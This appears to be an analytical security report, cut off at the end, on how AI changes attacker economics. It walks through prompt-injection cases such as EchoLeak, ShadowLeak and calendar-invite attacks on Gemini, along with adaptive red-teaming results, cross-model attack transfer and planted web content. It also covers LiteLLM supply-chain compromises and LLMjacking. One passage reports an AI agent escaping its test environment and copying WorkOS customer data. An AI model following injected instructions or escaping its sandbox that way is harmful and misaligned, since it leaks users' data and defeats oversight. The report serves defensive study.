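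Denis Calderone, an executive at the security company Suzu Labs, warned against confusing many attempts with a working exploit on one server, or either of these with an exploit that succeeds across many different configurations. PHP's popularity seems to have led to attempts quickly, but technical difficulty limited how many succeeded, so there were far fewer easy victims than the proportion of websites using PHP would suggest. Its popularity had also put defenders on alert. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes how the flaws set off mass patching around the world.

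The premise is about whom attackers try to attack, so the lack of a disaster by 26 October is only weak evidence against it. The millions of attempts aren't conclusive evidence for it either, because the flaws were severe and widely publicised, and no equally severe flaw in an obscure language appeared that week for comparison. Some of the attempts also probably came from researchers and companies testing their own defences.

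More serious reports followed. On 28 October, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that hackers linked to China had used the flaws against targets in four countries and compromised 24 firewalls. A week later, *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) described an attack combining several flaws that "ravages servers". In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. Twenty-four compromised firewalls are few compared with millions of attempts, but a state interested in a particular government network may not need more.

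### Cheaper exploits for little-used software

The main objection to the premise is that AI may make popularity less important to attackers. Skilled people used to have to study a program for a long time to develop an exploit, whether it had a thousand users or a million. This made little-used software unprofitable to attack, even though much of it was poorly protected. Honest researchers neglected it too, because large projects often pay rewards for reporting flaws and small ones rarely do.

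In 2025, Carlini and colleagues tested how much of this work a language model could do. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the code of 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. The model reported possible vulnerabilities in 54 of them, and the researchers confirmed 19, three of them severe. One extension took instructions from a website whose address had expired, so anyone could have bought the address and sent harmful instructions to every user.

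The search cost $270, or about $14 for each confirmed vulnerability and $90 for each severe one. These figures exclude the researchers' time. The model couldn't build working exploits, and people had to check all 54 reports. Only one of the developers the researchers contacted replied and fixed the flaw, which suggests such weaknesses may remain unfixed for a long time.

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to AI agents that can attack thousands of systems with little human help. These attacks can be profitable even if most of them fail, because each attempt costs so little.

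In the earlier example, one assistant has 10,000 users and the other has 10 million, and each user is worth $10. Suppose the cost of an exploit for the smaller one falls from $50,000 to $1,000.

| Target | Cost of exploit | Gain | Users needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small assistant, before | $50,000 | $50,000 | 5,000 |
| Small assistant, after | $1,000 | $99,000 | 100 |
| Large assistant | $1 million | $99 million | 100,000 |

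Cheaper exploits make assistants with between 100 and 5,000 users worth attacking for the first time. The large assistant is still worth $99 million to an attacker, and an attacker who can afford to attack both kinds will do so.

An attacker with only $1 million may have to choose between the large assistant and many small ones. Before the change, that money would have paid for attacks on only 20 small assistants. Now it would pay for attacks on 1,000, which together have 10 million users, and the attacks would bring in $99 million. The large assistant has lost its advantage over the small ones as a group, although the attacker would have to find 1,000 suitable assistants and collect money from the users of each.

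Limited time can have the same effect. Suppose a team needs 50 weeks to attack the large assistant and is certain to succeed. Its profit averages $1.98 million a week, and it would have to attack 20 small assistants every week to match that. If the attack has only a 5% chance of success, the expected profit falls to $4 million, or $80,000 a week, and the team would do better by attacking one small assistant a week. AI agents that do most of the work would ease this limit, because the team could attack small assistants while continuing its work on the large one.

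The distinction between popular and little-used software also becomes less clear when programs are connected. Zhuo and colleagues expect attackers to enter through neglected software and move on to more sensitive systems. An obscure tool with 200 users may be worth attacking if one of them has connected it to a company's main AI assistant.

### Larger victims

AI could also help attackers reach larger, more valuable and better defended targets than they could before. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) call this "target uplift" in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They modelled nine kinds of attack, using RAND's five levels of attacker, and estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage they cause. Their results suggest that AI improves attackers' choice of targets as well as the speed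 and success of their attacks.

The evidence for this is weak. Nine human experts made estimates for only one of the nine models, the one covering ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. For the others, Murray and colleagues relied on language models simulating experts, and they describe the results as illustrative. In the one case where they could compare the two, the human experts predicted a much larger increase in risk than the language models did.

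The results also vary with how capable the AI is. With the AI available in October 2025, the estimated risk rose in seven of the nine models, but it fell for ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts' answers suggested that AI tools might mislead and hinder attackers. Murray and colleagues attribute part of the fall to a flaw in the method, because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which left out some of the most damaging outcomes. The estimated risks were substantially higher when the researchers assumed an AI that could complete every task in two standard tests of hacking ability.

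There is now better evidence that AI can help attackers with popular targets. In 2025, Carlini and colleagues expected little-used software to be affected first, because they thought language models were not yet good at finding new flaws in popular software. But Irei says AI discovered the PHP flaws, and PHP is one of the most widely used programs.

If exploits for popular systems also become cheaper, attacking those systems will be only slightly more profitable, but many more people will be able to afford it. If the cost of attacking the large assistant fell from $1 million to $10,000, the profit would rise by only 1%. But an exploit that would have taken the entire budget of a well-known criminal group at RAND's level 3 would now be affordable for an individual professional hacker at level 2.

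## Attacks through the content an AI system reads

With prompt injection, an attacker can misuse an AI assistant without breaking into it, just by writing something the assistant will read.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Ordinary software can keep commands apart from data. When a customer types a name into a well-written web form, the program passes it to the database as a value, which the database never runs as a command. A language model has no such barrier, because its input is one long sequence containing the developer's instructions, the user's request and whatever the assistant has retrieved. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give the right parts priority. But this priority is a learned tendency rather than a fixed rule, so the right wording can overcome it.

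An attacker who hides instructions in an email doesn't need to choose a victim. Anthropic points out in its safety report on the model Claude Fable 5.1 that the same email sent to a thousand inboxes could compromise every assistant that summarises one of those inboxes.

Criminals have begun to attack AI systems through the content those systems read. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found emails designed to manipulate both their recipients and the recipients' AI assistants.

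### From an email to leaked data

In 2025, the company Aim Security discovered a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a firm's email and documents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the attack, known as EchoLeak, as a combination of features that were useful on their own:

1. The attacker sent an email to an employee.
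2. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with the firm's own material.
3. The model followed the instructions in the email and collected private data from elsewhere in the firm's files.
4. The model put the data into a request to an outside address, where the attacker could read it.

The employee didn't have to click on anything, whereas an earlier flaw in the same product, which *Trust No AI* (2024) describes, required a click. A researcher found the earlier flaw in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July.

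Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, which protected every customer at once. It knew of no attacks on customers.

A similar flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when a user had connected it to Gmail. Hidden instructions in an email could make the tool find private data in the inbox and send it out by visiting a web address that contained the data. The request came from OpenAI's computers, so the victim's employer might have found no trace of it in its own records. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

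These flaws show that two of the most widely used assistants had much the same weakness at the same time. Researchers found both flaws before any known attacker did, so neither is evidence of what criminals were doing.

### More connections and more permissions

Every service that supplies text to an AI assistant gives outsiders another place to write text it will read. The security company Tenable found three flaws in Google's Gemini assistants, which Google has since fixed. They affected the personalisation of search results, a tool that reads activity logs from cloud services, and the web browsing tool. Outsiders can often add text to such logs by sending a request to the service that keeps them. Fixing any one of the flaws would have left the other two open.

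How much an attacker gains from a successful attack depends on what the AI system is permitted to do. Nassi, Cohen and Yair showed that instructions hidden in a Google Calendar invitation could make Gemini delete events, leak the user's emails, stream video of the user, or open the windows and turn on the boiler in the user's home.

Suppose an attacker emails 100,000 AI assistants, and one in every 1,000 follows the instructions hidden in the email. If each of those 100 assistants can forward mail that is worth $20 to the attacker, the attacker earns $2,000. If each can pay a false invoice for $2,000, the attacker earns $200,000 for the same effort. A model that was ten times as resistant would cut the invoice earnings to $20,000, which is still ten times the $2,000 from forwarded mail.

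### Attackers who adapt

The simplest way to test a defence is to run a fixed list of known attacks. Leading models now resist nearly every attack on the older lists, but a persistent attacker whose attack fails will change it and try again.

The newest test of this kind, from Google DeepMind, is *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). A group of AI agents attacked seven models in 100 invented scenarios, with up to 320 tries at each. In one scenario, an assistant was booking a tutoring session, and the attackers tried to make it record health measurements that the user had never mentioned. The table gives the number of scenarios in which each model resisted the strongest attacker.

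| Model under attack | Resisted the first 150 tries | Resisted all tries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 5 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1 | 1 |

Persistence made a large difference. The attackers beat Gemini 4 Argon in 13 scenarios within 150 tries and in 34 by the end. Their skill also mattered. When the researchers replaced Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker with the three Flash models, the target Argon model resisted the first 150 tries in every scenario. Progress in AI therefore improves attackers as well as the models they attack.

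The test probably overstates the danger to Gemini's users. The researchers switched off Google's defences outside the model, and the hidden instructions asked for harmless actions, which a model has less reason to refuse. In a separate test with those defences on, a weaker attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in only six of 80 scenarios, though the attacker had just 25 tries at each.

Defences that do well against fixed lists of attacks have failed against attackers who adapt. In 2025, Milad Nasr and colleagues tested twelve popular defences that had stopped nearly all attacks in earlier tests. Kurakin and colleagues report that adapting the attacks raised their success rate from nearly 0% to over 90%.

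Fixed and adaptive tests can rank models in opposite orders. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes results from a fixed test in which attackers with 15 tries succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 5.9% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic also reported that an adaptive attacker with 200 tries at each of 40 coding scenarios succeeded at least once in 27 scenarios against Opus 5 and in seven against Sonnet 5. The fixed test covered other kinds of work besides coding, which may explain part of the reversal. A company that chose between the two by the fixed test alone could have picked the model that a persistent attacker could beat more easily.

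How much an attacker gains from repeated attempts depends on whether each attempt has a fresh chance of success. If it does, and the chance is always p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table compares this formula with the results for an older model in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Attempts | Measured success | Formula, with p = 4.7% |
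|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

Repeated attempts turned an attack that usually failed into one that usually worked. The first ten attempts helped almost as much as the formula predicts, but the next ninety helped much less. This is probably because some situations are easy to exploit and others are very hard, so an attacker who has failed fifty times is probably facing a hard one.

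Real attackers have less freedom than these tests allow. As Anthropic points out, they usually don't know how the target has set up its assistant, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. But anyone can open an account with a popular assistant, practise on it, and send victims only the text that worked. The provider may notice the practice, but each victim receives only one email. Attackers can't practise this way on an assistant that one firm built for itself, so they have a reason to target shared systems besides the number of users.

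### Attacks that work on several models

An attacker can reach more people if text written to attack one model also works on others. The security company Gray Swan tests for this by collecting attacks from its public competitions and running them on models that were not in those competitions.

The results in Anthropic's report cover 1,804 attacks from 2026. An attacker with 15 tries succeeded 1.0% of the time against Claude Fable 5.1. The rate was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company, and between 24% and 53% for most of the rest. Gray Swan had chosen attacks that worked on many models, so a typical attack would transfer less often.

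These results also show how quickly a fixed test goes out of date. The success rate against Opus 5 was 4.8% on this newer set, more than double the 2.0% Schneier quoted, although the testing conditions had also changed.

The attacks come from people competing for prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one competition, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Andy Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger one held the year before.

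| | Published July 2025 | Published March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Attempts per success | About 29 | About 31 |

Participants beat every model at least once in both competitions. The rules were different, so the similar success rates don't mean that models had failed to improve. In the later competition, an attack also had to leave no sign of itself in the agent's final answer. The earlier one included direct attacks, in which the attacker types the instructions as the user. These succeeded 5.7% of the time on average, compared with 27.1% for instructions hidden in outside content.

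In the later competition, the success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the most vulnerable models, almost never worked on Opus 4.5.

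*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a summary by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), suggests that widely effective attacks may exploit a weakness that many models share in how they follow instructions. One participant's attack template worked, with small changes, in 21 scenarios and on nine models. In a talk, *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou described a similar pattern in the 2025 competition, giving transfer rates of 15% to 50% depending on the model.

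An attacker who wants as many victims as possible may therefore do best to start with the model that is hardest to attack. A successful attack on Opus 4.5 took about 200 attempts on average, compared with about 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it was far more likely to work on other models.

Transfer also weakens the case for spreading firms across different models to protect them. In the earlier example of ten equally popular models, a flaw in one affected only a tenth of the firms because the flaws were unrelated. If an attack on the hardest model also worked on 44% of the firms using the other nine, it would reach about half of all firms.

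This is a rough estimate from only 44 attacks, and participants could see what worked on one model before attacking another. Old attacks also become less effective. Kurakin and colleagues note that attacks from the competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. Firms that keep using older or weaker models don't get this protection.

### Content planted on the web

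Many assistants search the web before they answer, so anyone who publishes a page may be able to influence their answers. Some publishers hide instructions in the page. Walsh (2026), in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, compares this to the old trick of putting white text on a white background to rise in search results. The same trick has now appeared in a US court filing. Kurakin and colleagues mention researchers who hid requests for favourable reviews in their papers, in case a language model reviewed them.

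Other publishers fill pages with flattering or false claims, rather than instructions, and rely on the assistant to repeat them. Defences against prompt injection help little here, because the assistant is correctly treating the page as information. Dehghantanha cites research in which a few planted documents were enough to steer a system's answers.

Companies do this to sell products. Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues (2024) found in *GEO* that changes such as adding statistics and quotations could raise a page's visibility in AI-written answers by up to 40%. They measured visibility by how much of an answer draws on the page and how early that part appears, not by sales. The advantage should shrink as competitors make the same changes.

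The effect of propaganda is more disputed. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, tested ten chatbots on false claims spread by the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian sites. The chatbots repeated the claims in about 33% of their answers. Some questions were neutral, but others assumed the claim was true or asked for an article promoting it.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) asked four chatbots a different set of questions. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Pravda sites. They concluded that this happened mainly on subjects that reliable sources had hardly covered, and doubted that the network had manipulated the chatbots systematically.

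The two results are compatible because they measure different things. NewsGuard's test shows what can happen when users ask about a planted claim, sometimes in a leading way, and the later study is probably closer to what most users would see. Both tested models from 2025, so their percentages may not apply to current assistants. If gaps in coverage are the main cause, a propagandist would have more success with an obscure local dispute than with a famous war. Even a 5% rate could be worthwhile on an assistant with hundreds of millions of users if enough of them asked about the subject.

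### Defences and what they cost

Developers have made the models much harder to fool. The Decoder reported that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 tests of web browsing in Anthropic's own software. In an experiment that Willison (2026) discussed, some 2,000 people sent about 6,000 emails to an assistant running Claude Opus 4.6, and none extracted its secret.

Willison still advised against using such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed. Even if all the attempts were equally good, 6,000 failures would not rule out a success rate as high as about one in 2,000. At that rate, an email sent to a million assistants would succeed about 500 times.

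Newer and more capable models aren't always safer. In *INFUSE* (2026), an average of 19.6% of attacks succeeded in tests without added defences. The rate was 26.3% for GPT-5, 12.6% for the newer GPT-5.4 and 8.4% for the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. The attacks also made models worse at the tasks their users had set.

Training a model to ignore instructions in the content it reads makes it less useful if the training goes too far. A coding assistant that ignored every instruction in a document couldn't follow the set-up steps in a manual, even when its user asked it to. The developer has to teach the model which instructions the user would want it to follow, and an attacker can imitate those.

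Experts also disagree about whether training can ever solve the problem completely. Schneier thinks prompt injection is impossible to prevent in general, and OpenAI has said that it may never be fully solved. A commenter on Schneier's post replied that this might be true only of current models, which process all text as a single stream, and that other designs could keep trusted and untrusted text separate.

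Providers also add detectors that look for hidden instructions before the model acts on them. In Anthropic's adaptive coding test, detectors cut the share of successful attempts against Fable 5.1 by nearly 80%, from 9.26% to 2.05%. But the number of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded at least once fell by only about 40%, from 31 to 18. Detectors therefore did less to stop a persistent attacker than the drop in the success rate per attempt suggests. VentureBeat reported a similar result from February 2026, when Anthropic's safeguards lowered an attacker's chance of success by the 200th attempt from 78.6% to 57.1%.

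Software around the model can also separate trusted from untrusted input. CaMeL, a design by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, uses two models. One writes a plan from the user's request alone, and the other reads emails and web pages but can't use any tools. Ordinary software carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a set of rules before every action. An email can therefore supply an address or a date but can't add a step to the plan. A rule against sending private data to unknown addresses would also have blocked the last step of EchoLeak.

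This protection doesn't depend on the model detecting an attack, so repeated attempts don't weaken it. In a standard set of tasks, CaMeL completed 77% with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The design is least suited to tasks where the outside content determines what the assistant should do, such as "deal with whatever this email asks for". It also can't stop false information in an email from appearing in a summary of it.

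The remaining option is to withhold the actions attackers would most like to use. *Trust No AI* describes how Amazon stopped its business assistant, Amazon Q, from displaying clickable links after a researcher found that they could carry data out. This closed the route completely but removed a feature that many people find convenient. An assistant could instead ask the user to approve each action, but if it sends 60 emails a day and each takes 20 seconds to check, the user loses 20 minutes a day and may soon start approving them without reading. Asking only about messages to new recipients outside the firm would take far less time and still catch most attempts to send data to a stranger.

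Google combines several of these defences in Gemini and says it aims to make attacks more difficult and expensive. Preventing an assistant from taking certain actions also reduces what an attacker can gain. In the earlier example, if the assistants could not pay invoices, the gain would fall from $200,000 to $2,000 even if the model remained just as easy to fool, but employees would have to make the payments themselves.

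## Attacks through the software and credentials around the model

Attackers can also misuse a company's AI system by stealing the keys held in the software around its model, without fooling the model itself. Gateways are an obvious place to look for these keys, and attackers compromised LiteLLM, a popular gateway, twice in 2026.

### Why gateways are worth compromising

LiteLLM lets a program call more than a hundred models from different companies in the same way. A firm can run it as a server or install it as a library in its own software. Either way, it needs a key for every model provider the firm uses, and the machine it runs on often holds passwords for databases and cloud accounts too.

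Many organisations also install LiteLLM without deciding to, because other AI tools depend on it and install it automatically. Companies rebuild their software automatically, sometimes many times a day, and each build may download the libraries it needs. Unless the developers have pinned a library to an exact version, the build usually takes the newest one. If an attacker publishes a malicious version, these builds install it without anyone clicking on a link or opening a file.

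### March 2026: through a security scanner

The first attack began with Trivy, a free program from Aqua Security that checks software for known vulnerabilities. Developers often run it during automated builds, where it may be able to read the credentials they use to publish their software.

On 19 March, a hacking group called TeamPCP used one of Aqua's service accounts to publish a malicious version of Trivy. According to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026), the group also changed 75 of the 76 version labels on the add-on that runs Trivy in the build system of GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. Most projects that had chosen an older version by its label would therefore still have run the malicious code.

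LiteLLM's build process installed Trivy, and the project believes this is how the attackers got in. Five days later, they published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public repository of Python software. The first appeared at 10:39 UTC, with the malicious code in the gateway program. The second followed 13 minutes later, and its code ran whenever Python started on the computer, even if nobody was using LiteLLM. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the code searched for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, encrypted them, and sent them to an address that resembled one of the project's own.

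A mistake in the malicious code led to its discovery. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes how the code started a new copy of Python, which ran the code again and started another copy, until a developer's computer ran out of memory. The developer traced the problem to LiteLLM and published his findings. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* (2026) puts the discovery at 11:48 UTC. About an hour later, the attackers flooded the online discussion of the problem with spam and used a stolen account to close it.

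LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. NHS Digital (2026) puts the quarantine at 13:38 UTC, which would mean they were available for three hours. LiteLLM warned that anyone who had installed or upgraded the library before 16:00 might be affected.

The number of victims is even less certain. In August, the security company CloudSEK estimated that the attack had affected 2,500 organisations, possibly including Nvidia, Samsung and Salesforce. The OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) also cites 434,000 software pipelines, the automated processes that build and test programs. But SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) notes that CloudSEK described its figures as reconstructed exposure that still needed independent verification, so they aren't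 a count of confirmed breaches.

A rough check suggests that far fewer pipelines installed the malicious code. LiteLLM's nearly 100 million monthly downloads average about 2,300 a minute. At that rate, people would have downloaded it about 93,000 times in 40 minutes and 414,000 times in three hours, including older, safe versions. Customers who used the project's official Docker image, a ready-made package containing the gateway and everything it needs, were safe because the image used pinned versions.

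### October 2026: through a key nobody revoked

The second attack began on 27 May, when a LiteLLM developer published by mistake a file containing the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. The team soon noticed, removed the file and listed its keys for cancellation, but never cancelled the master key. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) is the project's own account of what followed.

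On 10 October, more than four months later, an attacker used the key to enter the agent system. That system held a GitHub token so that its agents could propose changes to LiteLLM's code. The agents needed only limited permissions, but the token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and gave the attacker control of all its code. The attacker used the token to steal tokens from two engineers, then searched other internal systems, mainly for keys that gave access to AI models.

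On 21 October, the attacker changed the release process to take code from a lookalike project, "Berri-AI" instead of "BerriAI". Publishing a release normally required approval from an account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed this rule that week to publish fixes faster, so the attacker could start the release with one stolen token and approve it with another. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway.

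The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) gives the times:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:40 | The malicious version appears on PyPI |
| 11:46 | Malicious Docker images follow |
| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reports the attack |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the malicious version |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing or replacing the Docker images |

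LiteLLM's team learned of the problem shortly before 13:00, almost an hour after Machluf's report.

Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reported the security company Wiz's estimate of about 49,000 downloads of the malicious version. LiteLLM's usual download rate implies nearly 240,000 downloads of all versions while the malicious one was on PyPI. About four in five were therefore probably of other versions, which suggests that pinning protected many users. There may also have been fewer than 49,000 victims, because one company's builds may download the same library many times a day.

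Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was trying stolen logins for Amazon's cloud service to see which AI models the logins gave access to. As of 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release.

After the March attack, LiteLLM rebuilt its release process with stronger checks and started signing its Docker images so that users could verify where they came from. But in October, as LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges, its own process built, signed and published the malicious version. The valid signature confirmed only that the software came from LiteLLM's release process and couldn't show whether LiteLLM controlled that process. The October attack exposed users of the public Docker images, who had been safe in March, but not customers with the private enterprise version.

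### Did the attackers choose LiteLLM for its reach?

In March, TeamPCP first attacked Trivy, which LiteLLM and other projects ran. Trend Micro calls this kind of damage "high-value collateral." LiteLLM's wide use therefore explains how many people were at risk better than why the attackers got into LiteLLM.

LiteLLM's popularity may still have influenced what TeamPCP did with the library's publishing credentials once it had them. But the group also compromised the Python library of Telnyx, a communications company, so it may have used whatever publishing credentials it had stolen. Trivy's own reach more plausibly explains why the group originally chose to attack it, since compromising Trivy gave the attackers a way into many other projects.

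The October attack is better evidence that reach matters. By 10 October, the attacker controlled LiteLLM's code and could search its systems without anyone noticing. Eleven days later, the attacker gave up that secrecy to publish a release that thousands of people could inspect. This makes little sense unless the attacker wanted access to LiteLLM's users. But the attacker may not have chosen LiteLLM for its reach at first, because someone searching GitHub for exposed keys could have found the master key by chance.

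Other attackers have targeted LiteLLM itself. The security company Sysdig observed attacks that directly targeted the parts of LiteLLM's database that store provider keys and other credentials, as reported by Penligent (2026). Someone trying the same attack on every website would not have known where to look. Many LiteLLM servers are also easy to enter. Shriki (2026), in *Off Guard*, found that nearly one in ten of about 3,000 public servers accepted a default key or required no key.

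Two compromises in seven months show that LiteLLM faces repeated attacks, but they don't establish that the same attacker was behind both. The attackers gained access in different ways, and LiteLLM has not identified the October attacker. Both malicious releases contained code that ran whenever Python started, but by October anyone could have copied this technique from published reports. By the time of Martin's article, Australian police had charged two men they alleged were members of TeamPCP.

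### Stolen AI access as a product

The October attacker's interest in AI models fits a type of crime called LLMjacking, in which a thief runs AI models with someone else's key or cloud account and the provider bills the account's owner. The thief may use the access personally or sell it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reports that underground markets now target credentials for language models.

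Markovic (2026), in *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills*, reported charges of more than $100,000 in a day, and The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) puts the cost at $1 million for the worst-affected organisations. These are the worst cases, so a typical stolen key is probably worth much less.

Read and McCarthy (2026), in *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, traced what happened to two business keys that attackers had stolen from a platform where customers stored them. Events for one of the keys unfolded as follows:

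1. Within 30 minutes of the theft, someone tested the key with a single request. The request for Claude Fable 5.1 failed, but a second attempt with Claude Opus 5.5 worked.
2. Over the next few days, a small program sent between 14 and 120 requests a day. It used the other key at almost the same times, apparently to check that both still worked.
3. Four days after the first test, someone tried one request on each of many models, then ran a script to find the account's limits. Heavy use began 22 seconds later.
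4. Over the next 30 hours, the intruder made about 800,000 requests, of which about 90% succeeded. It ended when someone disabled the key.

This sequence would fit a seller who kept stolen keys working until a buyer appeared, though one group could have done all of it. Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026) reports Wiz's figures for two such cases, in which intruders made about 2.5 million requests and ran up about $100,000 in charges, an average of about four cents a request.

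The seller earns less than the victim loses, because buyers expect a discount. If stolen access sold for 20 cents per dollar of normal charges, $100,000 worth would bring in $20,000. Selling it may still be attractive, because nobody can take back the computing time once a model has answered a request, so the seller avoids the difficulty Herley described in turning access into money.

This changes which victims are worth attacking. A young company may have no valuable secrets and no money to pay a ransom, but it probably has an AI key. Suppose a malicious library steals working keys from 2,000 such companies, and each key can run up $500 in charges before its owner disables it. Selling that access at 20 cents on the dollar would earn the thief $200,000. Software can test every key, so the thief does little work per victim and doesn't need to read any files.

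Stolen access doesn't last, since owners can disable their keys as soon as they notice, which helps explain why thieves test them so quickly.

Some buyers may also want stolen accounts for distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Distillation takes a large number of answers, so stolen accounts would reduce its cost. OpenCode and CommandCode, two coding services that attackers breached in October, attributed the attacks to attempts at distillation. The companies are in a good position to see how intruders used the accounts, but would find it harder to know what anyone did with the answers afterwards.

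### The breaches of autumn 2026

Read and McCarthy counted at least nine AI developer platforms that disclosed security incidents in October. Most are much less famous than OpenAI or Amazon, but developers run software on them and often store keys there as environment variables, which are settings a program reads when it starts. One stolen set of environment variables can give an attacker access to accounts at several other companies. Public reports of the attacks described intruders looking specifically for these settings, especially those that gave access to AI.

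Northflank, which hosts other companies' applications and databases, disclosed a breach on 30 October. It told customers to assume the attackers had decrypted all their environment variables and to replace every key. Some customers had already reported that strangers were using their AI keys. Northflank had not said how the attackers got in or how many customers were affected.

Two days later, Trigger.dev, which runs background tasks and AI agents for developers, disclosed that an attacker had obtained some customers' environment variables. Allam (2026), the company's chief technology officer, wrote in *Security Disclosure* that the company had blocked the method of attack and emailed the owners of the affected accounts. Allam didn't report any misuse of the stolen keys.

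In *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*, Arghire (2026) grouped these two breaches with a third at WorkOS, which provides login systems for other companies' software. Two days later, WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) instead attributed the incident to an AI agent that had escaped from its test environment while a security researcher was testing its hacking ability with a program called ARTEX.

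The agent found an internal WorkOS tool that was open to the internet and accepted a predictable credential meant only for developers' own machines. The agent then copied customers' contact details, account histories and excerpts from sales and support conversations. The researcher came forward and confirmed deleting the data without sharing it, and a forensics firm matched the researcher's evidence to WorkOS's records. Because nobody had chosen WorkOS as a target, the breach is not evidence of what attackers want.

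The WorkOS case shows why a cluster of similar breaches should not be assumed to be one campaign. ARTEX is open source and has hundreds of modified versions, and McCarthy and Ramati (2026), in *Agentic Attacks in the Wild*, attribute its use to many unrelated operators. They also report twenty further incidents in the three weeks after Wiz's first count. One operator tried stolen keys, public sign-up pages, password resets and open storage at more than a dozen organisations. In one successful attack, the intruder used stolen code-storage credentials to reach the victim's build process, and from there its cloud accounts and more keys.

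Such an operator seems to try many organisations and follow up wherever something works. This opportunistic approach can still lead to shared systems, because AI agents can find out with little effort which platforms with thousands of stored keys are easy to enter. An interest in concentrated credentials therefore explains the autumn breaches better than an interest in famous products does.

### A poisoned connector

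Attackers can also compromise the connectors that link AI software to models and tools. On 11 May 2026, researchers at Aikido Security discovered an attack, known as Mini Shai-Hulud, in which someone had published malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages. One of the Python packages was the library that developers use to connect their software, including AI agents, to models made by the French company Mistral.

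The malicious code ran as soon as a program loaded the library. An assistant connected through it could have leaked credentials before the model read any input, so training the model to resist prompt injection would not have prevented the leak. Connectors for email, calendars and other tools carry a similar risk if they run on the user's computer, because a malicious connector can use any permissions the user has given it.

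This attack did not affect LiteLLM. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) on the Mistral incident explains that the gateway calls Mistral's service directly and never installs the library. Its users could therefore keep using Mistral's models safely unless they had installed the library for another purpose. The large number of unrelated packages suggests that the attackers wanted to spread widely rather than target Mistral specifically.

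### Comparing the cases

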